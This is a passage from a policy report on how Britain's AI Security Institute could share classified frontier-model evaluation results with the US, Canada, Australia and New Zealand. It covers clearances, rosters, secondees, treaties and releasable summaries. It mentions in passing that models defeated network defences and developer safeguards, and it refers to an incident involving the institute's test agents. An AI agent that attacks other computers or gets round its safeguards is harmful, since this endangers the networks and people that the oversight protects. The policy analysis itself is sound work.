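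The governments also had to define joint information. Their definition covered projects developed together, and could include separate work if they had agreed to divide a project into phases or to adopt the best results of independent efforts. American information did not become joint merely because the US had given it to Britain. A board with members from both countries decided doubtful cases and had to be unanimous.

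AI evaluations raise the same question. If AISI and US CAISI agree to run different tests on one model and combine the results, each might assume it owns the results of its own tests. Under the 1950 definition, the board could have treated all the results as joint, and AISI would have needed American consent to show Canada even its own. The two institutes should decide who owns which results before they start.

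In 1950 each country could employ third-country nationals on classified work at its own discretion, as long as it took adequate precautions. The rules are stricter now, and a Canadian engineer would usually need written American approval to do such work.

AISI cannot rely on the 1950 exceptions today, because they covered military information, they came before the 1961 agreement, and nothing published shows that they are still in force. But their approach to some joint information at the lower levels is worth copying. The exceptions let the two governments agree at the start of a project which countries might receive the information, and either government could then release it to those countries without asking again.

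### AI institutes and their access to models

**Canada** launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. It belongs to the federal industry department and does much of its research through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research charity. AISI may therefore want to consult some academics, who are less likely than officials to hold a clearance.

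**Australia** announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025, within the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The institute is much newer than the UK's AISI, and its department does not normally handle intelligence about hackers. The Australian Signals Directorate may be a more practical partner for classified cyber findings.

**New Zealand** does not appear to have a dedicated AI testing institute. AISI's nearest partner for a hacking evaluation would probably be the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of New Zealand's signals intelligence agency. Its staff are more likely to have suitable clearances and secure rooms, but less likely to have tested frontier models.

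Canada, Australia and New Zealand have had less access to unreleased models than Britain. The Star reported that Britain's AISI was the only government tester outside the US to receive Claude Mythos Preview, although Canada and Australia both had institutes by then. An institute needs its own agreement with the developer, and the US government's consent may matter too, as AISI found in September.

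An institute that has never had access to a model will find a classified report on it harder to use. Suppose AISI tells the Australians that a model can get past a certain network defence. If they cannot run the model, they can warn the people who rely on that defence, but they cannot check whether the finding is right. When AISI asks the developer for permission to share its findings, it should therefore also ask about access for the Australians.

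#### The International Network

Australia, Canada, the UK and the US, but not New Zealand, are also founding members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025. The other founders were the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

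The network helps its members develop common ways to test models. Its first joint exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, so nobody needed a clearance or a developer's permission to take part.

The network is useful for comparing methods, but not for sharing classified information. A report that the US has released to all Five Eyes countries can go to New Zealand, which is not a founding member of the network, but not to founding members such as Japan and France. To discuss a classified finding at a network meeting, AISI needs an unclassified version that every owner of the information has approved.

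### Sharing a UK-US finding with Canada and Australia

Suppose AISI and US CAISI have finished the joint cyber evaluation described earlier. The model solved four of the National Security Agency's five SECRET tasks and used the same unusual method on several of AISI's private tasks. The developer's notes explain why its safeguards did not stop the model. AISI and its American colleagues put all this into a SECRET report, which AISI wants to show to one evaluator each at the Canadian and Australian institutes.

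AISI helped to write the report, but it controls only part of it. Before either evaluator can read the whole thing:

1. The US government must approve the release of the American results to Canada and to Australia. Its earlier decision to release them to Britain is not enough.
2. AISI must approve the release of its own results. If the report also used GCHQ intelligence, GCHQ must agree too.
3. The developer must allow both new institutes to see its notes.
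4. If US export controls apply to the notes, the developer needs a licence or exemption that covers Canada and Australia.
5. Canada and Australia must each give an assurance about their evaluator. The US and UK must accept it, along with the evaluator's nationality.
6. The governments must agree how Canada and Australia will protect the report, because the 1961 agreement is only between the UK and the US.
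7. Each evaluator must have a need to know and an approved place to read it.

The work grows faster than the number of countries, because each owner has to consider each recipient.

| What the review needs | UK and US only | With Canada and Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to share the American results | 1 recipient: UK | 3 recipients: UK, Canada, Australia |
| Permission to share AISI's results | 1 recipient: US | 3 recipients: US, Canada, Australia |
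| Permission to share the developer's notes | 2 recipients | 4 recipients |
| **Total permissions to share** | **4** | **10** |
| Governments vouching for foreign readers of the American results | 1 | 3 |
| Countries outside the US that need an approved place | 1 | 3 |

The ten permissions can be requested and granted in fewer than ten letters. US officials could mark their results for release to Australia, Canada and the UK in a single decision, and the developer could name all four institutes in one contract amendment. Any owner can still approve one country and refuse another. If the Americans approve Canada but hesitate over Australia, AISI can brief the Canadian first.

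AISI could also send only what it owns, so that it doesn't have to pass on anyone else's secrets. US officials could send their results directly to Ottawa and Canberra under their own agreements, and the developer could share its notes under its own contracts. But the Canadian and Australian evaluators would then receive three documents at different times, and might miss the connection between them that made the report worth sharing.

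If the evaluators mainly need to protect their own countries' networks, an unclassified warning may be enough. It could describe the method and the defence it beats without revealing the American tasks or the developer's safeguards. The owners would still have to approve the wording, but readers would not need clearances, and AISI could also ask to send it to New Zealand.

The list of owners can grow after the report is finished. If the Canadian evaluator reruns AISI's tasks on another model and adds her results, Canada becomes an owner too. AISI and the Americans would then each need Canadian consent before showing the new version to Australia.

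## Choosing a standing arrangement for repeated reviews

AISI and its allies could settle many of these questions once a year instead of once per model. The easiest way is probably to keep a list of evaluators whose clearances the other government has already accepted, and to write reports from the start so that allies can read them. Neither step appears to need a new law. A treaty would take much more work and would be worthwhile only if the countries regularly exchanged classified tests and results. None of these arrangements would stop a government from holding a model back altogether, as the White House asked American developers to do in September 2026.

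### A roster of evaluators with standing assurances

Suppose AISI puts eight evaluators on a roster. The British government gives the US a security assurance for each, and the British Embassy files one request for recurring visits by all eight. American disclosure officials decide in advance what the eight may see, such as every model's results on the five SECRET hacking tasks. When a model arrives, AISI sends whoever is free and knows most about the problem.

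If the National Security Agency tested six models in a year, AISI would wait 21 working days once under a standing arrangement, instead of six times. After that, each visit would need only 72 hours' notice.

The AUKUS partners (Australia, the UK and the US) have already agreed what an assurance should contain for one very sensitive subject, submarine reactors. Under the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement for the Exchange of Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information* (2024), the sending government gives the visitor's full name, date and place of birth, citizenship, official position and type of clearance, including how thorough the investigation was. A roster of people who review AI models could hold the same details, plus any second nationality and each clearance's expiry date.

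The main burden is keeping eight people cleared and available, which is easiest if they already handle classified material. Someone also has to keep the list up to date. If an evaluator leaves AISI in March and nobody tells the Americans until June, they may start to doubt the other seven entries.

No government appears to have published a roster like this for AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a different kind, a list of private testing firms that Britain's accreditation service would certify. A certificate would show that a firm is good at testing models, but not that a foreign government trusts its staff, who would still need clearances for classified work.

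### Permanent secondees

AISI could keep one researcher at US CAISI at all times and host an American in London, with each replacement arriving before the last person leaves. Much of the benefit would come from informal contact. AISI's secondee may hear about a planned test weeks before anyone writes a report on it, and can ask her hosts to write up the results in a form Britain can receive. She can still report home only what the US has released.

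AUKUS partners already embed staff in each other's agencies. Vice Admiral Sir Chris Gardner told MPs in December 2025 that Britain had people in the Australian Submarine Agency and that Australians worked in his own agency, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The submarine programme will last for decades, which makes a permanent post easier to justify. But many AI evaluations are over in weeks, so AISI would need enough joint work between evaluations to keep a secondee busy.

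Someone on a long posting can also lose their clearance at home. The engineering firm Mott MacDonald complained in evidence for the Defence Committee's *8th Report* (2026) that an expert who loses a clearance while helping an AUKUS partner has to apply again, and cannot be "professionally useful" on their return. Before sending anyone, AISI should get written confirmation that their British clearance will stay active while they are away.

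All this is easier with small numbers. Steve Carlier, who runs Rolls-Royce's submarine business, told MPs that moving people between the AUKUS countries was not a particular problem at the current scale but would become one as numbers grew, according to the Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) from October. The defence minister Luke Pollard also thought the visa system worked for present numbers. But the committee's press release, carried by Wired-Gov, warned of bottlenecks and future backlogs, though two or three AI researchers would hardly add to them.

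### An approved community of people and organisations

In an approved community, governments approve each member instead of each transfer. The main British and American example is the Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty, signed in June 2007, which lets members exchange many military items and technical data without getting an American arms-export licence each time.

The UK government's *United Kingdom / United States of America Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty* (2020) and the US and UK governments' *Implementing Arrangement Pursuant to the Treaty Concerning Defense Trade Cooperation* set out how it works:

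1. A British company applies to the Ministry of Defence. It must meet the "List X" standard for secure premises, and officials also look at its foreign ownership, its export record and its dealings with embargoed countries.
2. Both governments have to agree to admit it. British departments join separately, by approving their own facilities.
3. Members exchange items only for purposes the treaty covers, such as joint operations and research programmes on lists that the two governments have agreed.
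4. Members keep records for at least five years. They need approval from both governments to pass anything to an outsider.

The existing treaty would rarely help AISI because it covers items on the US Munitions List, which does not ordinarily include frontier models built for the public. But the two governments could copy the idea by having the Commerce Department exempt a list of approved testers from any licence requirement it places on a model.

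A short list of approved testers might have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off two models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality. Anthropic could have checked the nationality of the listed testers quite easily, so AISI's researchers might have kept their access.

An AI version should not copy all the treaty's terms. In Britain, everyone except serving members of the armed forces needs at least an SC to see an item sent under the treaty, even if the item is unclassified in the US. Unclassified American material also gets a RESTRICTED marking when it enters the community. Under similar rules, the Canadian engineer would lose access to an unclassified model that she can now test under contract, at least until she had been in Britain long enough to get an SC.

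Membership is also easy to lose. If either government wants to remove a company, it tells the other, which has 24 hours to argue in the company's favour. The first government can then have the company suspended. The two governments consult within 30 days, and the company is removed if either still wants it out. A testing firm could therefore lose access during an evaluation and may never learn why.

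#### How much companies used the trade treaty

The treaty had a slow start. The US government had already fought what the Federation of American Scientists, in *Licensing Exemptions, Round Two*, calls a "bruising battle" with House Republicans over licence-free exports to Britain. A treaty let it avoid the House but still needed the Senate's approval. Two years after the signing, Bromund (2009), in *The U.S.-U.K. Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty Merits Early Consideration*, was still urging American lawmakers to take it up.

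The results seem to have been disappointing. *How to Expand Defense Trade Cooperation*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank that supported the aim, has a section on why this treaty and a similar one with Australia "have not worked". In 2024 the AUKUS governments introduced a separate licence exemption with its own list of members. They would have had less reason to do so if companies had been content with the treaties.

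The newer list has grown unevenly. The British minister Maria Eagle told Parliament that 98 British organisations were on it and another 171 were in the approval process, Airforce Technology reported. Australia had 344 members, largely because it was moving over companies that had already joined under its own trade treaty. The Defence Committee's chair said in October 2025 that some companies were waiting months or longer. Harry Holt of Babcock, a large defence contractor that joined early, said the list was working well and made exchanges a little faster.

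But Holt also told the committee that the three countries still classified documents and cleared people in their own ways. Sophia Gaston, a researcher at King's College London, told MPs that the lack of recognition of clearances and classifications had "profoundly inhibited" the reforms, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum UK Parliament Hears* (2025). An approved community for AI would have the same problem. It could deal with export licences, but a member who wanted the National Security Agency's five tasks would still need an accepted clearance and a disclosure decision.

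### A treaty on one subject

Governments can also write a treaty that covers a single kind of information. The AUKUS partners did this for submarine reactors in November 2021, and their agreement took effect 11 weeks after they signed it. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's published text contains several terms that an AI treaty could borrow:

- **Vetting:** Each government investigates people by its own criteria, shows those criteria to the other two and tells them about significant changes.
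- **Access:** Nobody gets access "solely by virtue of rank, appointment, or security clearance". Their official duties must require it.
- **Urgent cases:** A government can grant a provisional clearance from the records it has to hand if a delay would harm the national interest. It must start the full process at once.
- **Unclassified material:** The recipient protects sensitive unclassified information at least as well as the country that sent it.

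The last two would be especially useful. A provisional clearance could let a specialist join a review before the model is released, and the protection for unclassified material could cover government reports that draw on a developer's notes.

Other terms would suit AI badly. A government may pass an ally's reactor information only to nationals of the three countries, which would exclude the Canadian engineer. All three governments must also agree before outside organisations take part. If AISI found a flaw using information exchanged under such a treaty, it might need agreement from the US and Australian governments before telling the developer, the only one able to fix it.

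Companies in the submarine programme have noticed a similar gap. Carlier told MPs that the three-way treaty lets governments share technology, while the 1958 agreement between Britain and the US also lets companies exchange it directly, and he wanted the newer treaty to allow this too. An AI treaty should name developers as permitted recipients from the start, since they build the models and apply most of the fixes.

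A treaty also takes effort to maintain. The 2021 agreement ran to the end of 2023 and could renew automatically for at most two more years. In *Report 224* (2024), an Australian parliamentary committee backed a successor and asked Parliament to scrutinise any further documents arising from it. A treaty on AI would probably need changing more often than one on reactors, because a definition of "frontier model" can be out of date within a year.

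The submarine partners also had reason to sign a treaty because American law lets the US share core nuclear weapons and reactor secrets with other countries only under a special agreement. AI institutes face no comparable law for a set of hacking tasks, which the US can release under its ordinary disclosure rules. The governments can therefore begin exchanges without a treaty on AI, although one would make them more predictable.

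### Summaries that allies can read

As a last option, American officials could divide each assessment into an unclassified page of conclusions, a SECRET section for Britain, and a separate annex for anything no foreigner may see. Intelligence agencies often do something similar, using a "tear line" to separate the text they can share more widely from the rest.

For a model that solved four of the five classified tasks, the unclassified page might read: "Classified testing raised our estimate of this model's ability to attack company networks. Testers should look closely at how it steals passwords." AISI and the Canadian engineer could both act on this the same day. She would know where to focus her own tests without learning what the classified tasks were.

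The timing of a review's shareable version matters a great deal. Sir Stephen Lovegrove, the UK Prime Minister's representative on AUKUS, finished a sensitive review of the partnership in December 2024. In November 2025 he told MPs that the government had sent a redacted version to the Australians and Americans, but that he did not know when or whether it would publish one (Defence Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). In April 2026, the committee was still asking for a public version.

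AISI sent a letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. The next day, he read parts of it to a parliamentary committee and promised to publish it that afternoon, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). AISI presumably wrote the letter with publication in mind. A short letter is easier to release than a long review, so comparing their release times is not entirely fair, but leaving secrets out of a document is much easier than removing them later.

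Summaries take a few hours of staff time per report, but they require the reader to trust the writer. AISI cannot check whether "raised our estimate" is based on four solved tasks or one, or whether the tasks were any good. It would be sensible for a cleared evaluator from the roster to read the full version occasionally and judge whether the summaries are fair.

### Rooms, computers and rules on publishing

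Classified work under any of these arrangements needs an approved room and, if evaluators want to rerun the tests, approved computers that can run a frontier model.

The AUKUS reactor agreement suggests what the countries would have to settle. Under it, each government approves its own sites. Computer systems must keep out cleared people who lack permission for this subject, and anything staff send electronically outside a secure area must be encrypted. Security staff from each country can also visit the others to see how they apply the rules. If American officials doubted AISI's security, they could use such visits to inspect its computers and list what to change, instead of making AISI wait for a model.

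AI models also pose a risk that submarine drawings do not, because a model running as an agent may attack other computers. After the incident with AISI's test agents in 2026, the Americans would probably want evidence that AISI's test computers cannot reach the public internet.

Building a suitable computing centre in both countries would be expensive. To avoid needing a classified supercomputer in London, AISI could send its 15 private tasks to the US, where American staff would run them in the same classified facility as their own five. A roster evaluator could attend and read all 20 results. AISI would have to trust the Americans with its tasks and would lose some control over how they ran the tests.

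Small testing companies would need help too. Lovegrove told MPs that having cleared staff and secure communications was difficult for small firms and not necessarily cost-effective. If AISI wants a six-person company to join a review, it should offer the company desks in AISI's own secure room instead of expecting it to build one.

The institutes should also agree how they will publish before the first test, while nobody knows whether the results will be embarrassing. The agreement should cover:

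- who owns a result that depends on both countries' tests;
- which scores can appear together without revealing a classified one;
- how long each government and the developer have to object, and whether silence counts as consent;
- whether AISI may publish its own unclassified findings if the US blocks a joint report.

AISI should insist on the last point. Its American partner had stopped publishing research by November 2026, so a rule requiring both to agree could mean that nothing is published.

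### Whether the allies should recognise each other's clearances in full

Under full mutual recognition, each Five Eyes government would treat a clearance from any of the others as equivalent to its own. An AISI evaluator with SC clearance could go to a SECRET meeting in Washington or Ottawa without a separate assurance from the British government. She would still need a reason to see the information, and its owner would still have to release it to Britain.

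There appears to be no public bill, agreement or official proposal from 2025 or 2026 for recognising security clearances across the Five Eyes, or for allies to test AI models together at a classified level. The closest is the Defence Committee's April 2026 recommendation that the British government produce a plan within six months for "mutual recognition or continuity of security clearances". It covers only AUKUS work, which leaves out Canada and New Zealand.

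When an MP asked about progress, Dan Jarvis replied on 8 June that the government would respond in full to the Defence Committee later (Parallel Parliament, *AUKUS*, 2026). The committee published the response on 9 July as its *1st Special Report* (2026). No recognition scheme appears to have followed.

In November, Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants a G20 deal in 2027. The G20 includes China and Russia, so a deal there is very unlikely to settle who may read American secrets.

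#### The case for recognition

Supporters mostly argue that it would save time. Gaston and the Defence Committee both see clearances as a practical obstacle to work the governments have already decided to do together. Michelle Scrogham, the MP for the town where Britain builds its submarines, said some of her constituents had lost jobs because their clearances did not come through in time.

However, those constituents were waiting for their first British clearance, and recognition by the US or Australia would not have helped them. More vetting capacity did help, according to Steve Timms of the shipbuilder BAE Systems. Recognition would also save little time for an AISI evaluator who already holds SC. American officials use the 21 working days before her visit to confirm who she is and to decide what she may see, and they would still have to make that decision.

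The scarcity of experts is a better argument for recognising clearances. Perhaps a few dozen people understand both frontier models and how state hackers work, and it is wasteful for any of them to sit idle for months after changing countries. Holt hoped that easier movement of people would help the AUKUS countries manage peaks and troughs in their workloads. But the committee's other suggestion, continuity, would solve much of this more simply. Britain could keep a secondee's clearance active while she is abroad without accepting another country's vetting.

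Supporters can also point out that the allies face the same threats. AISI warned Burnham in a letter that companies are now using AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development. Burnham told MPs that hackers appeared to have used AI in a late-November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Attacks like this are a strong reason to share warnings quickly but a weaker reason to merge vetting systems, because a warning can reach an ally in an unclassified summary.

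#### The case against

The five countries have different vetting rules, for example on polygraphs and citizenship. Carlier expected the AUKUS countries to keep three separate systems, linked by "statements of equivalence" and agreed rules for handling documents, similar to Rolls-Royce's existing arrangement with the US.

Calvin Bailey, an MP who had worked in a Five Eyes organisation, thought that was too modest and that everyone should handle secrets the same way and use the same language. His approach would be more convenient, but Carlier's already works. Equivalence also lets a country add a check where it cares most, such as a polygraph for one intelligence compartment.

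Accepting every clearance from the other four countries would also create a counter-intelligence risk, because a foreign spy who got through the weakest system could try to get into all five. Lovegrove would keep sharing rules strict in the most sensitive areas, such as a submarine's acoustic signature, which would make the submarine much easier to find if an enemy learned it. A technique for defeating a model's safeguards is similar, since a single leak could make it useless to defenders and valuable to attackers.

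Under full recognition, cleared people would still see only what their work requires, which limits the damage one spy could do. But a government that relies on another country's vetting also needs to hear quickly when someone that country has cleared gets into debt or trouble. The reactor agreement requires close contact between the agencies responsible for this, but it covers only a few submarine specialists. Full recognition would need the same contact for everyone with a clearance in five countries.

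Finally, governments want to keep control. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that the US would ultimately make many of the decisions on recognition. An administration that wanted to test American models first "because they're American companies" is unlikely to give up its say over who reads the results. The allies could let each government veto individuals, but officials would then have to look at each name, which is roughly what they do now with assurances.

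The case against recognition seems stronger, at least for AI reviews. Five governments would have to change their vetting policies, and an AISI evaluator would still need a disclosure decision. Statements of equivalence, continuity for secondees and a roster would give AISI most of the benefit much sooner.

### Matching the arrangement to the review

AISI can combine these options. It could ask for layered summaries now, set up a roster before the next major model, and add a secondee if the two institutes start designing tests together. An approved community or a treaty makes sense only if exchanges become too frequent for the people on the roster to handle.

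| Arrangement | Type of review it suits best | What has to be in place first |
|---|---|---|
| Each institute's own contract with the developer | Unclassified tests of an unreleased model | Nothing new, unless export controls apply |
| Summaries written for release | Reviews where the ally needs the conclusion more than the method, or has uncleared staff | Agreement on layers and markings before testing starts |
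| Roster with standing assurances | Short, repeated visits to read classified results | Cleared evaluators and an advance decision on what they may see |
| Permanent secondees | Long projects to design new tests together | Rules on what each secondee may report home |
| Approved community | Frequent exchange of export-controlled models with institutes and testing companies | A new US licence exemption and an agreed list of members |
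| Treaty on one subject | Constant exchange of classified tests and methods, such as those for cyberattacks | A negotiated text that names the institutes and lets them warn developers |
| Full mutual recognition | Large joint teams whose members often move between countries | New vetting policies in all five countries |
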